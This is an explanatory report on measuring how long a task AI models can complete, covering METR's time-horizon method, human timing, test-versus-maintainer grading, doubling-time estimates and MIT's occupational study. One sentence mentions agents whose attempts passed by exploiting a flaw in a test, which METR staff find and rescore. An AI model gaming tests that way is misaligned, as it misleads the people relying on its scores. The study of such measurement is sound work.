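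Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 of the jobs and asked it to estimate the times. Claude was nearly as good as the developers at ordering the jobs by length, with a rank correlation of 0.44. It was clearly worse at judging how much longer one job would take than another. On a measure that also accounts for how far apart the times are, Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67.

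Claude overestimated how long short jobs take and underestimated long ones. These errors matter little for a rough average, but they matter much more in an estimate by task length because they move tasks from both ends of the scale towards the middle. An analyst using these estimates would find too few five-minute tasks and too few five-day tasks, and might conclude that AI fails at medium-length work when some of those tasks were really long.

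An AI model can also read a transcript of someone working with AI and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff. To check the method, five staff estimated the times for 34 transcripts themselves. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, and mostly too high.

METR suggests several reasons for the overestimates. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It processed each transcript separately, so it could miss that someone had undone the work or started again in another session. It also estimated the time for a generic "experienced software engineer", while staff tend to do the kinds of work they are fastest at. The check has a weakness too, because it compares the model's guesses with people's guesses rather than with measured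 times.

AI models can agree on which tasks take longer and still disagree on how long each one takes. Epoch AI asked three leading models to estimate how long thousands of changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken an engineer without AI. The models agreed almost perfectly on which changes would take longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

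Epoch AI also told the models to imagine an engineer who already knew the code, and to leave out meetings and waiting for reviews. The professionals METR timed start out unfamiliar with each problem. If the contractors in METR's small comparison are typical, a change that Epoch AI lists as a ten-minute task could appear in METR's data as taking an hour or more. The two sets of lengths therefore aren't comparable without adjusting for this difference.

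Paid trials remain the best source for the length of a particular task, but estimates are good enough for ranking tasks by length. A sensible compromise is to collect estimates for the whole list, time people on a sample of tasks from every length, and use those times to correct the estimates. The sample needs to include the longest tasks, because errors there affect the most hours.

### Deciding what counts as done

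The last choice is the standard that the AI's result has to meet. Automatic tests take the least effort to run. A program checks the result, grades the same work the same way every time, and can grade thousands of attempts overnight. METR's main suite uses these tests. They suit tasks with a clear right answer, but they miss qualities that nobody has written a check for, such as whether a colleague could understand the work.

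Expert graders can judge those qualities if they know the work well enough. Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to faults in METR's own code on a scale from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to use). Maintainers' grades correlated with one another at about 0.9, but contractors' grades correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Maintainers were also faster, taking three and a half minutes per solution while contractors took eight.

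An employer may want a stricter standard, under which the person responsible accepts the result without editing it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this standard with automatic tests, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to an agent, a program that lets an AI model use tools and work through a task in steps. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

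The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project as it stood. The table shows the share of solutions with each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
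| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

The tests caught code that didn't work, as they were designed to. The other four problems were about as common in solutions that passed as in those that failed, so the test results were almost no help in detecting them. On METR's main suite, the same model succeeded about half the time at tasks of around an hour, so 38% on these slightly longer jobs is close to what one would expect. The success rate fell from 38% to zero because the standard for judging a job done changed.

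Zero also understates how useful the agent was. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours the work originally took. A manager who counts only finished work would miss this possible saving, which might be large depending on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check the result.

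The study is small, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects they were judging. Both projects are large and have strict rules, so a company with looser rules might have accepted more of the work. METR also used a simple agent with little tuning. The result is good evidence that the two standards can differ greatly, but not that they always differ this much.

A larger follow-up dealt with some of these weaknesses. METR (2026) recruited four developers who maintain three open-source projects and had them review 296 AI-written changes, mostly by Anthropic's models, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so some disagreement is normal even over good human work, and it would be unfair to expect AI-written changes to have a 100% approval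 rate.

METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI's approval rate by 68%, so 34% approval would become a score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be different for current models. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a short round of corrections.

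Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects may reject good solutions, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid way of solving the problem. In its follow-up, METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. It found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of them. On that evidence, the tests in this set accept bad work far more often than they reject good work.

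Using another AI model as the judge costs little and can assess qualities that automatic tests miss, but its verdict depends heavily on its instructions. In its study of staff transcripts, METR instructed the model to treat work as successful if the user moved on to a completely new topic without complaint. People also move on when they give up or haven't yet noticed a mistake. METR did not separately check how well the model distinguished success from failure, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than those of someone who has to use the work.

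### Checks for a published figure

Before relying on a figure for the share of tasks AI can do at a given length, a reader should be able to answer four questions about it:

1. Whose time defines the length? Look for whether the author timed people or relied on estimates, whether those people already knew the work, and what happened to failed attempts.
2. Which tasks does it cover? Look for the occupations, the longest task that anyone timed, and any long projects that the author split into short steps.
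3. What does the percentage count? A share of tasks, hours or wages needs a list that reflects real work, and a pass rate on a test suite is none of these.
4. Who or what decided that the AI had succeeded? Look for whether a person would have had to correct the result before using it, and how often human work passes the same standard.

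## Estimating the longest task an AI can complete

An AI may fail a task that takes a person one minute and complete another that takes most of a day, so "the longest task it can do" has no exact value. Researchers can instead estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the rate reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. METR published a method for doing this in March 2025, and most of the debate about how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer tasks concerns METR's results.

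### From test runs to pass rates

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. They wrote the 66 shortest tasks themselves. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, are software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a listed length of eight hours each. These examples show the range:

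| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for 30 times its original speed |

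Task lengths come from timing professionals or, for some tasks, from estimates, and both methods have biases. An AI agent attempted each task about eight times, because the same agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. METR now uses six attempts per task and limits how long the agent can work. Its staff also look for and rescore attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Every attempt has to count as a pass or a fail, so tasks with a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, need a pass mark. For HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the same target they had set for the people they timed. For RE-Bench, they used the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

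This gives each AI a pass rate on each task. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the pass rates of all their models, the logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to ten minutes is the same size of step as going from one hour to ten hours, because both multiply the length by ten.

### The formula and a worked example

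The next step is to fit a curve to each AI's passes and fails. The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success depends on the ratio of the task's length to the AI's horizon. If the two are equal, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. Frey and Osborne used the same S-shaped function to turn their scores into probabilities of automation.

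Suppose a hypothetical AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length (*β* = 1.08 with base-10 logarithms). Making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success to about a third. The odds are even for a two-hour task and about one to three, or a 25% chance, for a 20-hour task.

For a five-minute task, the horizon is 24 times the length of the task. The logarithm of 24 is 1.38, and multiplying it by 1.08 gives 1.49. The chance of success is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.49)), or 82%. The same calculation for all four task lengths in the example month gives these results:

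| Task length | Chance of success | Hours in the month | Expected hours of work in tasks the AI completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 97% | 10 | 9.7 |
| 5 minutes | 82% | 50 | 40.8 |
| 5 hours | 39% | 60 | 23.7 |
| 5 days (40 working hours) | 20% | 40 | 7.9 |
| Total | | 160 | 82 |

Over many such months, the AI would complete tasks that make up about 51% of the hours on average. The share would vary from month to month, because the AI either completes the five-day task or doesn't. This percentage doesn't measure the time the administrator saves, since someone has to check which results are good.

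Doubling the horizon only slightly increases the share of work the AI can do. With the same slope, a four-hour horizon would raise the share of hours from 51% to 57%, and a 40-hour horizon would raise it to 76%. A longer horizon adds little on short tasks because the AI already completes most of them, and the AI would still fail many of the long ones.

### Horizons at 50% and 80%

A model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so an employer who would have to redo the failed work may care more about the 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Either figure could be reported as GPT-5's horizon, so a horizon means little without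 its success rate.

The choice of success rate hardly affects the estimated growth rate. In the 2025 paper, 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tests could ruin the result. If one test in 50 rejected every correct answer, a perfect AI would pass only 98% of the time.

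The gap between the two horizons also shows how steep the curve is. METR's models typically have a fivefold gap, which corresponds to a slope of about −2 per tenfold increase in task length. The illustrative AI has an 80% horizon of about six minutes, a nineteenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is much flatter. Flatter curves are more typical of tests in other occupations.

Even the S shape is an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the curve "a convenient functional form" and compares it with exponential decay. Exponential decay assumes the AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. The models ranked in much the same order under both assumptions, and their horizons were roughly the same size.

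They can still disagree badly about tasks far from the horizon. Each of these three curves has a 50% horizon of exactly two hours:

| | Slope of −1.08 | Slope of −2 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 5 seconds | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Success at 5 minutes | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Success at 5 hours | 39% | 31% | 18% |
| Success at 5 days | 20% | 7% | About one in a million |
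| Share of hours in the example month | 51% | 49% | 43% |
| 80% horizon | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |

The share of hours changes fairly little, because a curve that is lower for long tasks is higher for short ones. But someone deciding whether to give an AI a five-day project would reach a very different answer for each of the three AIs, even though they have the same headline number. To estimate how much of a job AI can do, an analyst needs the whole curve, and preferably pass rates for tasks close in length to those in the job.

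### What a two-hour horizon means for a single task

According to METR, an AI with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks falls somewhere between always completing half of them and never the other half, and having a 50% chance on each one. METR gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

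Based on GPT-5's results, six attempts at each task would still leave a third of the tasks without a success. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only 2% of tasks would be left. Anyone who plans to let an AI retry would do better to learn which tasks belong to that third and give them to a person.

Other AIs show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that in 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent and had the chances of success that the standard curve predicts. Something other than length, such as whether the task needs a skill the AI lacks, must therefore decide many of the outcomes.

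A two-hour horizon covers only tasks in software and related fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's agents also usually finish tasks sooner than people do, partly because they often write in one go a program that a person would build up gradually, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs unattended for two hours.

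### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On that line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

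Records of failed attempts give some idea of what improved. The most common problem for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 of 31 failures. That was the problem in only two of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, which failed on harder tasks because it had passed more of the easy ones.

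The doubling time then fell. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This faster pace may be why press reports often give METR's original figure as four months, although the long-run figure in the 2025 paper is seven months.

A growth rate can be accurate even if the horizons are wrong. If METR's listed times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by recalculating the results under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

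Errors that vary with task length are more serious for the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If it did, the listed times for those tasks are too short, so METR underestimated both recent models' horizons and the rate of growth.

Kwa and colleagues may have met a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source software. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suggest that the people who estimated how long the tasks take were picturing someone who already knew the code, so the estimates may have been too low, especially for the easier tasks. This kind of error makes hard tasks look longer relative to easy ones than they are, which makes growth look faster.

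"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also tests whether the trend depends on its tasks being unusually tidy. It scores the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is good evidence against a plateau on moderately messy software work, but weaker evidence about jobs in which nobody writes down what the worker should produce.

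### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart gives every tenfold rise in horizon the same vertical distance, so readers will naturally assume that going from three minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results to estimate how difficulty changes with task length, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of length.

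Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but on average a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

To check that their curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest, and used it to predict the missing results. On average, their curve predicted better than the standard one on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves are nearly the same.

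The criticism therefore changes the earlier estimates more than the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers may be more reliable for comparing AIs with one another than for measuring how many minutes of work each can do.

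Nobody has established why the curve is flat there. One conjecture is that people need a few minutes to read the instructions and work out how to submit an answer, which would make some short tasks longer without making them harder for an AI. Whatever the cause, separating five-minute software tasks from 20-minute ones is of little use, though separating one-hour tasks from five-hour ones is worthwhile.

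### Why few long tasks make wide intervals

By early 2026 the leading models were passing most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

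The interval is so wide because only 19 of the tasks were longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Short tasks that an AI nearly always passes provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the few long ones.

A simplified calculation shows how much chance can matter. Suppose an AI passes exactly half of all tasks of a certain length, and the test includes 19 of them, each scored as pass or fail. About 95% of the time, its pass rate on those 19 will be between 28% and 72%. If the log-odds of passing fall by 2 for each tenfold increase in task length, an error of that size moves the estimated horizon by a factor of three in either direction. With 190 tasks, the factor would be about 1.4.

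METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. Some samples leave out most of the long tasks that the AI failed, and the curve then reaches 50% at a very long task length. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the curve at lengths where the suite has no tasks.

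The problem was partly foreseeable because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A figure above that limit was still good evidence that a model could do long software tasks, but not that it was better than another model with a slightly lower figure.

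### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and warned in their full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work.

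In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, about three times the yearly growth in the 2025 paper. At that rate, the five hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 would grow to about 50 a year later, which is consistent with the work-week figure.

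The increase is also close to the top of what an informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, a full work week. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in mid-2027. This calculation assumes that the pace will continue and, perhaps less plausibly, that a month-long task differs from a week-long one only in length.

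Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour task, but can often divide a month-long project into parts, and may finish sooner if they do. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each last a few weeks at most. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

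She doubts this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. She also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure long tasks by how many days a large team would need, which would better indicate how much of the work has to happen in sequence. For estimating labour hours, though, the time one person needs would still be the relevant figure.

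Results were weaker on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's ratings of models' test designs have nonetheless risen, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Both findings can be true only if a design can reach METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

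The gap is probably partly due to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. Tasks with automatic checks are also the easiest to put in a test suite, so a horizon based on them will tend to reflect the work that AI has improved at fastest.

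Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. For now, a horizon of about a work week applies to software tasks with checkable results, and an analyst who applies it to a manager's or researcher's whole week would have to justify that separately.

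## Success by task length across ordinary occupations

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can score automatically. In the largest study of other occupations, AI's success rate fell much less as tasks got longer. It was only about ten percentage points lower on tasks that take a person a working week than on tasks that take an hour.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech had experienced workers judge AI's answers to written tasks from their own occupations.

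### How the MIT study worked

The researchers used GPT-4 to select, from O*NET's 18,786 task statements, those that a language model might help workers finish in at least 10% less time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 63%. This step excluded tasks that are mainly physical, so the results for repair workers cover their paperwork and planning but not the repairs.

GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, each about 150 words or fewer and containing all the information needed to do the task. In a five-minute example, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three checks for one table, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In a one-week example, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for factory workers on a budget of $150,000.

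The study tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which were instructed to answer in no more than 700 words. Evaluators with at least six months' experience in the occupation each estimated how long the example task would take a person and rated five answers to it, without knowing that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more counted as success because it meant the answer met the minimum requirements and was usable without edits. One evaluator found factual errors in an answer that charged $6 for each half of a plate of calamari, when the discounted price was $3.

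Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 O*NET tasks after discarding and replacing about 43% of the data for poor quality. Models succeeded 60% of the time. Evaluators rated 49.7% of answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% as better.

These figures combine weak and strong models, all now more than a year old. The evaluators also didn't rate any answers by people, so the human pass rate is unknown. In METR's follow-up study, software maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes. If evaluators in other occupations are as strict, a 60% pass rate is closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% suggests.

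### A nearly flat success curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of S-shaped curve as METR. For all models together, the result was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

Here *p* is the chance of success, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at one length, the curve predicts 53% for tasks ten times as long. The researchers' fit to METR's data has a slope of −1.08, which would lower 60% to 34% over the same increase in length. The difference is even greater for single models, for which METR's typical slope is about −2.

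The table applies the MIT curve to the example month and compares it with the illustrative AI from the previous section, which has a two-hour horizon and a slope of −1.08.

| Task length | Success on the MIT curve | Success with a slope of −1.08 | Hours in the month | Expected hours AI completes on the MIT curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 79% (outside the data) | 97% | 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 minutes | 70% | 82% | 50 | 34.8 |
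| 5 hours | 59% | 39% | 60 | 35.2 |
| 5 days (40 working hours) | 53% | 20% | 40 | 21.1 |
| Total | | | 160 | 99 |

On the MIT curve, AI completes tasks that make up about 62% of the hours, compared with 51% on the steeper one. The curves differ more in which tasks AI completes, with five-hour and five-day tasks making up more than half of the completed hours on the MIT curve but less than two-fifths on the steeper one.

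The study has no evidence on five-second tasks. Only about 1% of its examples took less than six minutes, so even five-minute tasks are near the lower limit of its data. Leaving out the five-second tasks barely changes the result, which becomes 61% of the remaining 150 hours. The calculation also assumes that all of the administrator's work is the kind that AI can do in writing, which would not be true of an administrator who spends part of the day on the phone.

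Results varied by job family, O*NET's name for a broad group of occupations:

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | Not distinguishable from zero |
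| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | Not distinguishable from zero |

In half of the 22 families, the researchers detected no fall in success as tasks got longer. Some of those families had few ratings (legal work had 600), so the researchers could have missed a moderate decline.

Part of the overall slope comes from differences between occupations. Engineers' and programmers' tasks tend to be long and have low success rates, while healthcare assistants' tasks tend to be short and have high success rates. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, the slope flattened from −0.27 to −0.17. Length would therefore matter even less for an administrator than the example month suggests.

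The slope for computer and mathematical jobs, the field METR's tasks come from, is −0.29, close to the average for all occupations. Software work alone therefore can't explain METR's steep curve, so something about the tasks or the scoring must differ.

### Why a flat curve means gradual change at every length

Suppose AI's 50% time horizon grows tenfold. With a slope of −2 and a starting horizon of two hours, AI's success rate on five-hour tasks would rise from 31% to 77%, while its success rate on five-minute tasks would rise only five points because it could already do most of them. On the MIT curve, the same tenfold increase would add five to seven points at every task length from five minutes to five days.

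Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves", because AI might quickly go from nearly always failing at a worker's tasks to nearly always succeeding. They call the flat pattern "rising tides". In that case, fewer people would face a sudden change, but moving to longer tasks would give workers little protection.

The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, with success rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across lengths from five minutes to 24 hours. By contrast, larger models' advantage over smaller ones shrank as tasks got longer.

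In the same data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. Much of the difference arises because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. At a success rate of around 60%, doubling a task's length lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a new model needs to gain only about two points to double its horizon.

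In the equation for the best models, the slope is −0.308 and the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year. Doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by 0.308 × log₁₀(2), or 0.093. The yearly improvement makes that up in 0.23 years, so the doubling time is a little under three months. With a slope of −1.08, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of nine and a half months. Because the doubling time depends so heavily on the slope, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

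Horizons also become hard to interpret. The curve for all models crosses 50% success at a task length of about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. The same curve could lead to a headline that AI can do tasks lasting more than two working weeks, or to one that it can barely do anything.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. They regard these projections as an upper bound, because computing power may become harder to expand and improvements in methods may slow. Extending their equation to December 2026 gives a success rate of about 81% on 1.5-hour tasks, but the study included no models from 2026 to check this against.

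Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens warning against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. The study gave AI all the information it needed, which firms often can't do.

### Why the two slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason may be that the tasks are different. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, and one mistake can stop a program from working. A training plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

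In the study's simple model of this idea, a task of length *T* has a number of critical steps proportional to *T*^γ, and a fatal error in any of them ruins the result. The slope of the success curve is −γ/σ, where σ measures how much the number of steps an AI can get through varies between attempts. The curve is flat if longer tasks contain few extra critical steps (small γ) or if that number varies widely (large σ). The study didn't count the steps, so this is a possible mechanism and not a finding.

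The prompts probably matter too. A specialist who needs a week to design a leadership programme would normally spend much of it learning what managers want, what the union will accept and who could act as a mentor. The prompt supplied the constraints, so AI had only to write a plan, which is the part of the week's work it does best. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained prompts exclude work with other people and with software. They partly address this by keeping only examples that evaluators considered realistic and representative.

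The effect of the 700-word limit is harder to assess. The authors reply that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely cut an answer short. They add that a limit should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. That argument is convincing if evaluators marked down thin answers. But if they accepted a good two-page outline as the result of a week's work, the longest tasks would have been easier to pass.

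When the researchers counted only answers rated better than an average worker's, success rates fell for tasks of every length, but the slope became slightly flatter, at −0.21. A low pass mark therefore doesn't explain the flat curve.

Mistaken ratings could explain some of the shallow slope. The AI's plans for running a hotel or teaching a course were never carried out, so evaluators may have missed faults that would appear only in use, and longer plans have more room for such faults. Even random mistakes flatten a curve. If one rating in five were wrong, a true slope of −1.08 would look like roughly −0.6. Mertens and colleagues accept that judging only the final answer may add noise, but doubt that it biases their estimates much.

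Errors in the reported times also flatten the curve, because some tasks listed at a week would really take a day, and some listed at a day would take a week. In a simulation, the typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn −1.08 into −0.27, an error the paper calls implausibly large.

However, the simulation treats the reported times as exact and adds errors to them. Errors of that size would, on their own, spread the middle 80% of times over a range of more than 600-fold, but the middle 80% of the reported times cover only a 50-fold range, from half an hour to 25 hours. If the reported times already contain the errors, a rough calculation suggests that a typical error of about 2.4-fold would be enough to explain the gap. METR's experience with estimated lengths implies a typical error of about twofold, which would turn a slope of −1.08 into about −0.54. Poor time estimates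 may therefore explain much more of the gap than the paper allows.

Mertens and colleagues have better answers to two other objections. To check whether METR's curve looks steep because its data include tasks of a few seconds, which AI almost always passes, they removed the shortest tasks. The slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. They also fitted each model separately, in case combining many models had hidden steep curves for individual ones. Even the steepest of these curves were much flatter than METR's.

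The flat curve is most believable for written work that starts from a complete brief. Success will probably fall faster with task length if the AI has to find the information itself, or if a single error makes the whole result useless.

### Length in METR's study of other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used published scores from nine tests, had already found that task length predicts success much better in some fields than in others. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. When AI had to operate a computer by clicking and typing, its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

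These horizons are now well out of date, and some were uncertain from the start. For tests with only an overall published score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own software suite. If success actually falls much more gradually, the estimated horizon could be far too long or too short.

Video length had little effect on how well models answered questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though the model got nearly a fifth of the questions about the shortest videos wrong. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to the work, because the question stays about the same length.

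METR excluded tests where length was a poor guide to success, meaning that for more than half of the models, doubling the task length changed the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. On the MIT curve, the log-odds change by only 0.08 per doubling, so by METR's standard a time horizon is not a suitable summary of the MIT results.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other tests of occupational work don't report horizons, but the average length of their tasks is known. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take professionals seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. The AI usually does each task without further contact with the person who set it, and experts then compare its result with a professional's.

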